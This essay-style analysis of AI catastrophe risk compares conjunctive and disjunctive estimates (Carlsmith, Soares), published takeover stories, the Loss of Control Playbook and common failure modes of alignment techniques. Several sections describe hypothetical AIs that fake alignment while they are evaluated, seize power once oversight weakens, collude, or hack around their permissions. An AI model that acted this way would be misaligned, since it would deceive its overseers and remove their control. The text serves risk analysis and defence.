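Kapoor and Narayanan worry most that resilience needs legislators, agencies, hospitals and software companies to do their parts, an obstacle that money won't remove. They think the American government is bad at policy that depends on so many groups, which makes it tempting to restrict a few AI companies instead, since a president can do that with one order. Still, resilience doesn't depend on everybody finishing, because a hospital that repairs its software is safer even if the next hospital does nothing.

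### What both camps accept

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, November 2025) sets out what the two camps in its title agree on. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen speak for *AI 2027* in the essay. At a two-day workshop that July, the camps had looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find hardly any.

They all want more research on alignment, and other safeguards in case alignment fails. They would treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and would not let current ones control nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions on their own. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test systems during and after training, and the law to protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. They want governments to employ people who understand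 the technology and to watch for companies secretly using AI to improve AI very quickly. They also think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can use it.

They still differ over how long the other safeguards will keep working. Narayanan and Kapoor think that methods of controlling AI systems can provide much of the protection. According to *Common Ground*, the *AI 2027* team expects those methods to fail as AIs become increasingly superhuman, so they consider it extremely important to solve alignment first.

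The agreement is fairly good evidence that these measures are robust, because these people disagree about almost everything beyond the next few years. The list is also somewhat modest. It contains no position on open models, chip exports or slowing AI down, the policies that divide the camps. Most of its measures help people find out what is happening, and someone still has to act on that information. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their later essay that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on the points everyone accepts.

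### Different work for different worlds

People who can't agree on one measure can each work on the measure that fits the future they expect. Anthropic described a version of this in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company thought nobody knew how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, so it planned for three levels of difficulty.

In the optimistic case, existing training methods are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and disruption to jobs and international power. Anthropic's safety work would then mostly bring the benefits of AI sooner, and the company might turn to helping policymakers. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it, so the company would look for the dangers and for safer ways to train AI. In the pessimistic case, nobody can control a system much more capable than people. Anthropic would then collect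 evidence of this and try to persuade the world's institutions to prevent the development of dangerous AI.

The central part of what Anthropic called its portfolio was a robust choice, because better ways of measuring whether a system is safe would be useful in every scenario. They would reassure people in the optimistic scenario, catch problems in the intermediate one and help convince other people of the danger in the pessimistic one. Anthropic also warned that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed, much as in Bostrom's story.

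Anthropic now divides the work by task. Its Alignment team trains Claude to behave well, and tests and oversees the company's models. Its Frontier Red Team gathers evidence of new dangers and builds prototype defences. Some goals have deadlines. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company wanted an internal method of bypassing its chemical and biological weapons filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its public reward programme. It finished in October 2026, almost three months early.

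For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to fully understand how neural networks work internally. In 2023, the company thought interpretability might be the best bet if alignment proved fairly hard. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now favours research likely to help immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and the company has had to investigate incidents that included cyberattacks on real people and systems.

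Those are good reasons, but the change moves effort towards problems that have already appeared. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that alignment could still be as hard as the Apollo programme, and that little evidence so far rules this out. If he is right, some of the worst problems may appear too late for anyone to start working on them.

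### When a portfolio beats a robust choice

Suppose three failure stories each account for a third of the risk. A team trying to block a step that all three share has a 15% chance of success, while a team working on a separate fix for any one story has a 36% chance. A single team should work on the shared step, because that removes 15% of the risk on average, compared with 12% (0.36 × ⅓) for any one of the separate fixes.

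Now suppose there are four teams, and each extra team on the same problem adds half as much to the chance of success as the team before it. Putting all four on the shared step gives a 28% chance of success, so it removes 0.28 of the risk. Putting one team on the shared step and one on each fix removes 0.46, if the efforts are independent. A failure story then happens only if the shared work fails (probability 0.85) and its own fix fails too (probability 0.64), so the risk removed is 1 − 0.85 × 0.64 = 0.46.

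The answer depends on diminishing returns and strong fixes. If every extra team added as much as the first, four teams on the shared step would have a 60% chance of success and should all stay there. If each fix had only a 15% chance of success, a second team would add about 0.04 by starting a fix and 0.075 by joining the first team.

A field with hundreds of researchers is therefore more likely to need a portfolio than a small group is. Each person can still specialise, as long as they consider what others are doing. This largely addresses the worry that Wentworth's advice would lead too many people to work on the same bottleneck, since the bottleneck becomes less attractive as more people work on it.

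A portfolio works badly when the measures conflict. A government can't release a model to defenders everywhere and also keep it from spreading. A company can't halt AI development with a tenth of its staff while the rest train a stronger system, though the pessimistic case may require a halt. Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise between the two camps is unlikely to work for policies like these, but they call it healthy in research funding.

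The camps disagree even about the present balance of research. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI safety research focuses heavily on harmful capabilities, and they want more money for the questions that matter if AI is a normal technology. The AI Futures Project calls this false and says papers on subjects such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. The two sides are probably counting different fields, so a funder who wants a balanced portfolio has to decide what belongs in it before working out what is missing.

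### Planning towards one good outcome

A funder can do all this without describing what success would look like. Convergence Analysis argues that designing a strategy to reach one outcome is more straightforward than designing one to avoid a whole set of them. It recommends developing theories of victory, which are accounts of how the world avoids existential catastrophe. *AI 2040: Plan A* is a long example. A planner with one outcome in mind can work backwards to what has to be ready, and by when, instead of checking every proposal against twenty disasters.

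Convergence Analysis suggests that a useful success story should be plausible, guide action and be sustainable. Preferably, it should guide action in many different circumstances. For example, strong international regulation might be worth building in most circumstances, while a story that relies on alignment being easy is useful only if alignment is easy. To be sustainable, the story must have the risk keep falling after the immediate danger has passed.

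Sustainability matters because small risks add up. A steady 1% chance of catastrophe each year comes to about 63% over a century. If the yearly risk starts at 1% but shrinks by a twentieth every year, the total never goes much above 18%. Convergence Analysis accepts that a sustainable outcome may be too hard to reach directly, in which case a less durable arrangement could give people time to prepare a better one.

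Few success stories exist. Convergence Analysis found two earlier lists, one with six good scenarios and the other with five categories, and the two largely overlapped. Nora Ammann begins *Gradual paths to collective flourishing*, which she wrote with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, by saying that there aren't many detailed stories about how things could go well.

However, a strategy that is easy to design can still be unlikely to work. A success story needs every step to succeed. If it has six independent steps, each with an 85% chance of success, the whole story has only about a 38% chance of happening as written. To improve those odds, the planner has to ask what could go wrong at each step, which means writing failure stories. These are easier to write because they are narrower, covering how a particular treaty could fail, for example, rather than how a global catastrophe could happen.

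A planner can also achieve the outcome they aimed for and still miss a danger they hadn't planned for. A treaty on the most advanced AI could work perfectly while the hijacked devices and home-made pathogens in Kasirzadeh's scenario brought society down. Writing several success stories would help, and the planner could then look for steps the stories share, much as Wentworth does with his plans.

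## Whether catastrophe needs many conditions or any one of several

Suppose a catastrophe requires six conditions, each with a probability of 0.8 once the earlier ones hold. The probability of all six is 0.8⁶, or 0.26. Now suppose there are seven independent routes to catastrophe, each with a probability of 0.1. The chance of avoiding all seven is 0.9⁷, or 0.48, so the chance that at least one occurs is 0.52, twice the probability in the first case. This is why people care whether the risk from AI is conjunctive (catastrophe needs many conditions) or disjunctive (any one of several routes is enough).

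The figure of 0.52 holds only if the routes are independent. Seven routes at 0.1 each could give any total from 0.1, if they always happened together, to 0.7, if no two ever did. The six conditions don't have this problem, because each 0.8 is the probability of a condition given that the earlier ones hold. But these conditional probabilities are hard to estimate, and much of the dispute is about how badly people estimate them.

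### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known conjunctive estimate is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It divides one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems take power from humanity by 2070, into six premises. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI risk, gave his own probabilities for the same premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

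| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at powerful tasks, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| Building a version that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that will but still looks worth deploying | 40% | 90% |
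| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Soares's overall estimate is about 13 times Carlsmith's, although their estimates for any single premise differ by a factor of at most 2.4. The largest gaps concern how hard alignment is and whether a trillion dollars of damage would grow into a complete loss of control. Carlsmith expected people to respond to the damage. Soares thought few systems could do that much harm without also being able to kill everyone, and that society would waste any warning it did get, as he thought it had with COVID-19. Carlsmith answered that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people, the backlash might include research bans and threats to bomb other countries' computing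 centres. But he agreed that the two outcomes might be more closely linked than he had assumed, and was considering a higher estimate.

Carlsmith was very unsure of the 5%. When he tried low and high estimates for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also called the 5% a lower bound, because AI systems could take power without all six premises being true. For example, someone might build such a system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The 65% for the first premise now looks low, since Kokotajlo and others expect AGI within a few years. Setting it to 100% without changing the other premises would raise the original 5% to about 8%.

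### The multiple stage fallacy

Soares also objected that splitting an event into n stages and trying to sound reasonably uncertain about each pushes the answer towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the event is. That is 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of premises. Soares's own answers also varied with the number of premises. He gave 85%, 95% and 95% for a three-premise version of the argument, which comes to 77%, but his answers for six premises came to 69%. He took the gap as a sign that his later probabilities were too low.

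Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares's, had named this error in 2016 in *The multiple stage fallacy*. His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had given Trump a 50% chance of passing each of six stages. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of passing the other two. Under Silver's estimates, that chance would have been 25%.

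Yudkowsky thinks people usually make three mistakes together. They don't fully imagine that the earlier stages have already happened. If Trump had won four stages, he would be a much stronger candidate than Silver believed, so the last two should look easy. People also forget that there may be other ways to reach a stage. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so anybody can make an event look unlikely by listing enough stages. Ten stages at 90% each multiply to only 35%. To reach 90% overall, a forecaster would have to put each stage at about 99%, which sounds arrogant.

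Multiplying probabilities can still be valid. Jeff Kaufman had used many stages to estimate the chance that cryonics, freezing people in the hope of reviving them later, would work, and Yudkowsky had called that an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities assumed the earlier stages had gone well, and that he thought one path was far more likely than any other. He also wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. That seems fair, since one failed election forecast doesn't show how often the method misleads.

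Carlsmith made a similar reply to Soares. He thinks arguments really do differ in how many conditions must all hold, and that a good breakdown should reflect this. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and shortly afterward be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them requires several unlikely events, so the forecaster should multiply their probabilities. For AI, he thought three stages was close to the minimum: advanced AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. If something links the stages, such as general incompetence, he would make it a separate premise so people could argue about it directly.

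### Soares's list of what has to go right

A year after Carlsmith's report, Soares argued in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) that humanity's survival is a narrow target. He was responding to people who kept asking how he could be so sure of catastrophe, which they saw as the narrow target. He put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI at more than 90% within the lifetimes of people now alive.

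He lists many things that have to go right. There must be some way of using early AGI to protect the world, and a leading organisation has to know about it and accept it. That organisation needs time to make its system safe, which probably requires either a lead of several years or rivals who are just as careful. Governments mustn't get in the way. Alignment researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before there is an AGI to study. The organisation's managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and nobody there may leak the technology to a less careful group.

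Soares acknowledges that multiplying the chances of all these things would repeat the multiple stage fallacy, this time by underestimating the chance of survival. A world that could solve one of the problems would probably be good at solving the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product. However long the list, he can't put that chance below the probability that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be. He thinks he is probably right, and again cites the response to COVID-19, when American authorities obstructed private testing. He says his argument would fail only if competence about AI improved rapidly.

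One commenter, titotal, noticed that the list omits a premise. Failing at any of these tasks is fatal only if an early misaligned AI can defeat everyone who tries to stop it. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, defended the premise by arguing that human intelligence is a low bar. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, surpassed 2,500 years of human study after about 72 hours of playing against itself. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, though, so this is only weak evidence about a contest with armies and governments. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* treats the premise as disjunctive too, since speed, mathematical ability or the use of more hardware could each be enough for AI to quickly outperform human scientists. AI would stay near human level long enough for people to adapt only if it had none of these advantages.

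### Every route needs its own argument

Forum replies to arguments like Soares's complained that calling the risk disjunctive leaves most of the argument unstated. His comments on Carlsmith include a conjunctive argument about survival, in which humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and a competent research culture takes alignment seriously. Soares invented probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival.

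If survival requires all three conditions, then any one of three failures is enough to kill everyone. Defending that claim requires showing that humanity would probably die with less than 20 years to prepare, even if alignment were easy and the researchers were competent. Each of the other two failures needs a similar argument, and each argument has several premises of its own. Carlsmith had already pointed out that people might survive even if not all three conditions hold. Suppose they always survive when all three hold, and have a 30% chance when at least one is missing. The probability of survival is then 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or 46%, about twice the original 22.5%.

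*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, by the forum user TFD, describes the general error. A person who slightly overestimates the probability of each of many routes will greatly overestimate the total. If the seven routes at the start of this section had a probability of 0.05 each, the total would be 0.30 instead of 0.52. TFD adds that hardly anyone writes these numbers down. People just say that the case is disjunctive, so nobody can check whether they have overestimated the probabilities.

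Each side can therefore accuse the other of choosing the breakdown that suits it. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* suggests arguing about the particular probabilities instead, because any event can be written as either a conjunction or a disjunction. A conjunctive risk can still be high, since ten conditions at 99% each give about 90%, and a disjunctive risk can be negligible even with many routes if each has a one-in-a-million chance.

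### Both at once

Real disasters usually mix the two forms. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the simplest mixed structure, in which a disaster occurs if C1 and C2 both hold, or if C3 holds. For AI, C1 could be that a company trains a misaligned system, C2 that its tests miss the problem, and C3 that a dictator uses an obedient system to take power permanently.

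Say C1 has a probability of 0.5, C2 has a probability of 0.4 given C1, and C3 has a probability of 0.1 and is independent of the others. The first route, which needs both C1 and C2, then has a probability of 0.2, and the total risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.28. Better tests could remove the first route and leave a risk of 0.1. To remove all the risk, people would have to stop C3 and at least one of the other two. Sotala's chapter shows similar structures within Bostrom's story by listing several ways each step could happen.

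Survival has the same structure, with "and" and "or" swapped. People survive if C3 is false and either C1 or C2 is also false. In general, if any one of several routes leads to catastrophe, survival requires blocking them all. Soares's claims that ruin is disjunctive and that survival needs many things to go right are therefore equivalent.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, divide human extinction involving AI into five pathways. In one, nobody intends the killing. In the other four, a state, another institution, an individual or an AI system intends it. They call it tautological that humanity has to prevent all five to survive. Survival could still be likely, because a 99% chance of blocking each pathway, given success with the others, would mean about a 95% chance of blocking all five.

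Risk can also be conjunctive at one scale and disjunctive at another. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* argues that a single AGI project causes catastrophe only if its system has reasons to seize power, its developers fail to align the system, the system gets access to the outside world, and it is strong enough to win. The post gives these conditions probabilities of 0.35, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.8, each assuming the earlier ones, which multiply to 5.25%. Even with the much more pessimistic figures of 0.65, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.95, the first project would probably not end in disaster.

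But there will be more than one project, and a catastrophe at any of them is enough. The post puts the overall risk at around 25%. Five or six independent projects, each with a 5.25% risk, would produce that figure. The post forecasts a very large number of projects, but with highly correlated outcomes and with later projects being safer as developers get better at alignment and monitoring.

This affects which research to fund. If most of the danger comes after the first AGI, a method that aligns the first system but fails on stronger ones removes little of the danger. The post therefore recommends alignment methods that keep working as systems improve, and limits on who can build AGI, because later developers may be less careful. Someone who expects the first AGI to decide the outcome would care much less about such limits.

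### The view from the survival side

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, begins with four ways humanity could survive. In a technical plateau, nobody can build extremely powerful AI because the science is too hard. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. If neither happens, people may survive because the AI's goals don't lead it to destroy them (alignment), or because they can reliably detect and disable any system that would (oversight).

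Any one of these is enough for survival, so catastrophe requires all four to fail. That is the reverse of Soares's description, but it doesn't make the authors optimists. To get the probability of destruction, they multiply the four chances of failure, each assuming that the earlier ways of surviving have failed. If each way has a 90% chance of working, the risk is one in ten thousand. At 50% each it is about 6%, and at 10% each it is 66%. They also consider hypothetical people who give the four different chances. An "alignment fan", who gives alignment a 50% chance and everything else less, arrives at 22%. A "cultural plateau fan", who thinks a ban is the most likely to work but gives it only 30%, arrives at 48%.

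They argue that the most optimistic figures are unreasonable because every survival story faces serious difficulties. A ban needs agreement among countries that would each gain by breaking it. Oversight has to work for thousands of years, and small risks add up over that time. So although any one of the four stories would be enough for survival, oversight succeeds only if it never fails badly. The long period also makes their overall risk estimates hard to compare with Carlsmith's, which only run to 2070.

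Their method is also open to Soares's objection. An undecided person who gives each of four safeguards a 50% chance of working gets a 6% risk of catastrophe, but with eight safeguards the same person would get 0.4%. The defence is again to estimate each safeguard's chance given that the earlier ones have failed. A world that has failed to ban dangerous AI and then failed to align it probably has weak institutions and hurried developers, so its chance of running a perfect system of oversight should be lower than it would have seemed at the start.

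Survival stories are especially useful for showing how one kind of safety work can interfere with another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system that could destroy a small city, and a safety measure that stops it. With no disaster, nobody bans further research, and a later system gets past the same safety measure and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned the research in time. Someone looking only at accident stories would see only the benefit of the safety measure. Cappelen and colleagues want some researchers to work on turning accidents and near misses into political action, but they don't conclude that anyone should let accidents happen, since preventing one saves lives and may hardly affect the chance of a ban.

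### What a shared condition does to the total

The argument for working on shared steps conflicts with the argument that many routes make catastrophe likely. Suppose all seven original routes need one common condition with a probability of 0.2. If it holds, each route occurs with a probability of 0.5, independently of the others. Each route still has an overall probability of 0.1, as before. But the chance that at least one occurs is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁷), or about 0.198.

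| | Seven independent routes | Seven routes with a shared condition |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each route | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total risk | 0.52 | 0.198 |
| Total risk after blocking one route | 0.47 | 0.197 |
| Total risk after removing the shared condition | (there is none) | 0 |

The total is less than half as large when the routes share the condition, because they tend to occur together, and routes that occur together cause only one catastrophe. Blocking a single route then lowers the risk by only 0.002 or less, compared with 0.05 when the routes are independent, because the other six remain whenever the condition holds. Removing the shared condition removes all the risk. In the independent case, somebody would have to block five of the seven routes to lower the risk from 0.52 to about 0.19.

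The more stories share a step, the weaker the argument that risk is high because any one of them would be enough for catastrophe, and the stronger the case for working on that step. A group that cites its long list of stories as proof that catastrophe is likely, and the step they all share as proof that the problem is easy to attack, needs to say how likely that step is.

The conflict disappears if the shared condition is nearly certain. Suppose it has a probability of 0.95, and we lower each route's probability given the condition so that its overall probability is still 0.1. The total is then 0.51, almost as high as with independent routes, and removing the condition would still reduce it to zero. "Somebody builds very capable AI" is such a condition. A group can consistently believe that the danger is great and that removing one condition would end it, even if that condition is hard to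 remove.

This also helps explain how Soares can have both a long list of dangers and a high estimate of the risk. Many of the failures he lists are deadly only if alignment is hard, so they are less independent than they look. Because he is nearly sure that alignment is hard, this shared condition barely lowers his estimate. Someone who thinks alignment is probably easy would, for that one reason, think most of the listed failures are unlikely to be deadly. Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that alignment will be hard, because current language models get most of their decent behaviour from imitating human writing, and he expects future AI to learn through rewards for success instead. If he is wrong about how future AI will learn, many failure stories become less likely at once.

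Researchers can find out how hard alignment is and look for a solution, although nobody can remove the difficulty the way a government can remove a chip from a data centre. In the example with the shared condition, learning that the condition holds would raise the risk from 0.198 to 0.99, and learning that it doesn't would lower the risk to zero. No discovery about a single route could change the estimate by that much.

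A shared condition usually won't appear in every story. If six of the seven routes share the condition and the seventh is independent, the total risk is 0.28. Removing the condition cuts the risk by 0.18, leaving only the 0.10 from the seventh route, which would have looked minor beforehand.

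## Whether real stories share steps that one measure can break

The seven routes in that example share a condition because the example would not work otherwise. Published failure stories also share steps, but sometimes only because someone selected stories that contain the step, or used one word for two different events.

### What takeover stories have in common

By 2021, AI safety researchers were discussing at least seven stories in which AI systems take over. The stories differ in whether AI improves suddenly or gradually, whether one or several systems take over, and how the systems come to have bad aims. Developers may train a system towards the wrong target, or the system may learn an aim that has little to do with the target.

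| Story | AI progress | Who takes over | Source of the bad aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's seed AI | Sudden | One system | Either |
| Critch's "Flash economy" | Sudden | Several systems | The target is production |
| Christiano's slow decline (2019) | Gradual | Many systems | The targets are measurable stand-ins for what people want |
| Christiano's seized sensors (2021) | Gradual | Many systems | The target is looking good to human judges |
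| Critch's Production Web | Gradual | Many systems | The target is production |
| Christiano's influence-seekers (2019) | Gradual | Many systems | The systems learn other aims |
| Kokotajlo's front-runner | Gradual | One system | Either |

In the Flash economy, several systems become superintelligent within months and divide up the Earth and the space above it to avoid fighting. In Kokotajlo's story, one of many AIs buys more hardware than its rivals, improves itself faster and finally defeats everyone.

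In all seven stories, the AI systems are generally capable, make plans, and end up taking the most important decisions in pursuit of goals that people wouldn't want. We learn little from this shared step, because it is more or less the definition of an AI takeover, and a story without it would not have been included.

The misalignment step also varies more across stories than it seems to. A better training target would help in Christiano's 2021 story, where the systems pursue what their training rewarded. It might do nothing about his influence-seekers, which learn some other aim whatever the target is. If two steps count as the same only when one intervention could stop both, misalignment is at least two steps.

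Competition matters in most of the gradual stories but hardly at all in Bostrom's. A cruder training target leads to more visible accidents along the way, so the writer needs stronger competition to explain why people carry on despite them. Measures that reduce competition should therefore help most in the stories that give people the most warning.

On average, respondents to the 2020 survey put about half the probability of catastrophe on three misalignment scenarios, Bostrom's and the two in Christiano's 2019 post. They put 26% on war and misuse, and about 25% on everything else. By those figures, completely solving misalignment would leave at least a quarter of the risk.

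### Is deception one step or two?

In *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), safety researchers at Google DeepMind compared published accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. They distinguished two technical causes. In specification gaming, training rewards behaviour that the developers don't want. In goal misgeneralisation, a system behaves well in training but competently pursues a different goal in new situations. They also distinguished two routes to catastrophe, one through an AI that seeks power and the other through many interacting systems that people depend on and can't easily switch off.

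Five of the accounts, including Carlsmith's, combined both causes with power-seeking. The account that the DeepMind team found most plausible also combined them, and it was closest to a story by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. In Cotra's story, a company uses human ratings to train a model called Alex on many kinds of task. Alex learns to plan creatively, then works out that it is a model in training and what its evaluators want to see. It behaves well while people are in control and seizes power when their control weakens. The company is racing its competitors and takes only the most obvious precautions.

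The team concluded that researchers agreed on more than their arguments suggested, and mainly disagreed about how hard alignment is and what would count as a solution. Some of this agreement arose because the team had excluded disasters caused mainly by people using AI badly. In a 2023 post, *cheat sheet of ai x risk*, an intern also objected that the classification missed differences between the technical causes in some of the accounts.

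Steps that cover more stories tend to be less useful to researchers. *Threat Model Literature Review* credits Carlsmith's argument with covering many of the others, but faults it for suggesting few concrete research questions. Cotra's story makes narrower assumptions, but researchers could test whether a model like Alex, the AI in the story, learns to tell when people are evaluating it.

Deception was the most promising shared step, but one reader of the DeepMind findings doubted that it was a single step. Training on human approval already rewards an AI for misleading the people who rate it, so the AI may learn habits that deceive them without planning to. People do something similar when they convince themselves of a flattering account of events and then repeat it sincerely.

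A member of the team guessed that the odds were about 20 to 1 that a catastrophe from misalignment would involve explicit deception. He liked this detail because it gives researchers something to look for. If an AI knows it is doing something its designers didn't intend, a method for extracting that knowledge could expose it. He thought such a method might also catch habitual deception. The reader replied that the method would have to detect something more general than thoughts about deceiving humans, and that no current work was likely to produce one that could. Until somebody builds such a method, a group making a table of steps should probably give explicit and habitual deception separate columns.

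### Beyond takeover by machines

Later comparisons cover a wider range of stories. Critch and Tsimerman wrote examples for their five pathways to extinction, and three of the examples depend on industry that can run with little or no human labour. In the first, robots with legal rights come to dominate the workforce and the electorate, solar panels replace farmland, and most people starve. In the second, automation makes countries less dependent on trade, so they have less reason to keep the peace, and drones with pre-set "red lines" escalate a border conflict into a world war. In the third, robotics companies that can supply and defend themselves fight governments, and one company releases a pathogen.

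The Production Web and the worse ending of *AI 2027* also include self-sufficient machine industry, so the stories do share this step. But Critch helped to write most of them, which makes the recurrence weaker evidence than it would be from five separate authors. One measure might not be enough, either. Licences for robot factories could restrain the companies, but governments preparing for war would grant licences to themselves, so restraining them would require an arms agreement.

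The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI too heavily to stay in charge. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adds that people may hand over important decisions because of competition or trust in the AI's judgement. Stronger containment would help against an AI that is trying to escape, but it would help much less when people choose to give the AI control.

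### The Loss of Control Playbook

The largest attempt to collect actual scenarios is the *Loss of Control Playbook*, which Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) wrote for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They reviewed 130 works and kept any passage that explained in detail how AI could cause some outcome, whether as a story or as an argument. They then checked each passage against four official or expert definitions of loss of control, and forty scenarios met at least one.

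To compare the scenarios, the researchers tried to estimate the financial cost of each, but could do so for only 12. Four of these end in human extinction, two in pandemics and two in the failure of essential infrastructure. The others involve a war, a cyberattack, an economic collapse and an email assistant that gradually makes people anxious and distrustful. The cyberattack costs the least, with an AI stealing about $3 billion, followed by the email assistant, which adds $6.3 billion a year in medical bills. The researchers priced extinction at $543.5 trillion by averaging the world's total wealth with an older estimate that valued each life at $50,000.

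The 12 scenarios come from only eight works, two of which supplied three each. The pricing rule also favoured extinction, which Stix and colleagues acknowledge is unusually easy to price. They plotted severity against persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm continuing, but used the same cost estimate for both. Every point therefore falls on the diagonal, and the graph shows no more than a list of the scenarios in order of cost would.

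Stix and colleagues explain in a footnote that they grouped the scenarios by outcome rather than by cause because most had several mechanisms, often setting one another off, that they could not consistently separate. They had this difficulty even though they had kept only passages with detailed explanations. A group making a table of steps should expect the same difficulty.

### Limiting what an AI can reach

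The measures in the *Playbook* focus on three things that people outside the AI can change, and were not chosen by counting steps. Stix and colleagues would have preferred to start from an AI's capabilities and its propensities (how it tends to behave in real use), but experts don't agree on which of these could lead to loss of control, at what level they become dangerous, or how they combine.

The first is the deployment context, the AI's job and setting. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army is much less worrying than one that helps the same army choose targets. The second is affordances, the resources and opportunities available to the AI, such as internet access. The third is permissions, the actions it is allowed to take. An AI with access to a social media site might be allowed to read posts but not publish them. The basic advice is to give an AI only the affordances and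 permissions its task needs.

These limits have one clear advantage over better training because they don't depend on why the AI goes wrong. Stix and colleagues expect ordinary malfunctions to continue even if somebody solves alignment, and an AI without control of a power station can't switch it off, whether it is malfunctioning or misaligned. Chin notes that AI companies' safety frameworks generally assess capabilities, while risk management further downstream, which includes these limits, is less mature.

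RAND researchers reached a similar conclusion by another method. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), they examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious changes to the climate. They judged that AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could do enormous damage if somebody programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions. Access and decision-making power are close to what the *Playbook* calls affordances and permissions.

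Of the 12 scenarios, the limits would help most in three, all from a single work. In these, AIs that manage electricity grids cause blackouts, a security AI locks administrators out of hospitals and ports, and a military AI misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches jamming drones. In each case, the harm is done with powers that people gave the AI. In two other scenarios, the AI hacks its way to powers that nobody gave it, which limits could delay but might not prevent. The email assistant does harm without going beyond its job, using only the permission it needs to help with emails.

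Stix and colleagues expect the limits to work now and in the near future, but are less hopeful about the longer term. Companies and governments will want to give AIs more freedom because it makes them more useful, and a sufficiently advanced AI might persuade people to remove the limits or find a way around them.

The *Playbook* also leaves out gradual human disempowerment because its outcome is too uncertain. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, each permission may be sensible on its own, and the harm comes from all of them together. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) deals with this kind of story by treating control as something people, and humanity as a whole, can lose even if no AI gains it. It proposes ways to strengthen the human systems that people depend on.

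### Safeguards that fail together

A shared step seems a good place to put several safeguards, in case one fails. This works well if they fail for different reasons. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, independently, would all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same circumstances, they all fail 10% of the time, and ten are no better than one. Engineers call the failure of several safeguards for the same reason a common-cause failure.

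Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for common causes of failure among seven alignment techniques. Three are similar to ordinary training. In the first, people rate a model's outputs, and in the second, another AI rates them using written principles. In the third, weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor teaches a stronger model in the hope that it will surpass its teacher. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering involves finding and altering patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a task into parts for weaker AIs, and their combined work is used to train a stronger one. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own.

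The authors then asked whether each technique would still work under seven unfavourable conditions.

| Condition | Techniques likely to fail |
|---|---|
| Developers won't accept much extra cost or lower performance | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in jumps | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
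| AI systems collude | AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Alignment training generalises dangerously to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

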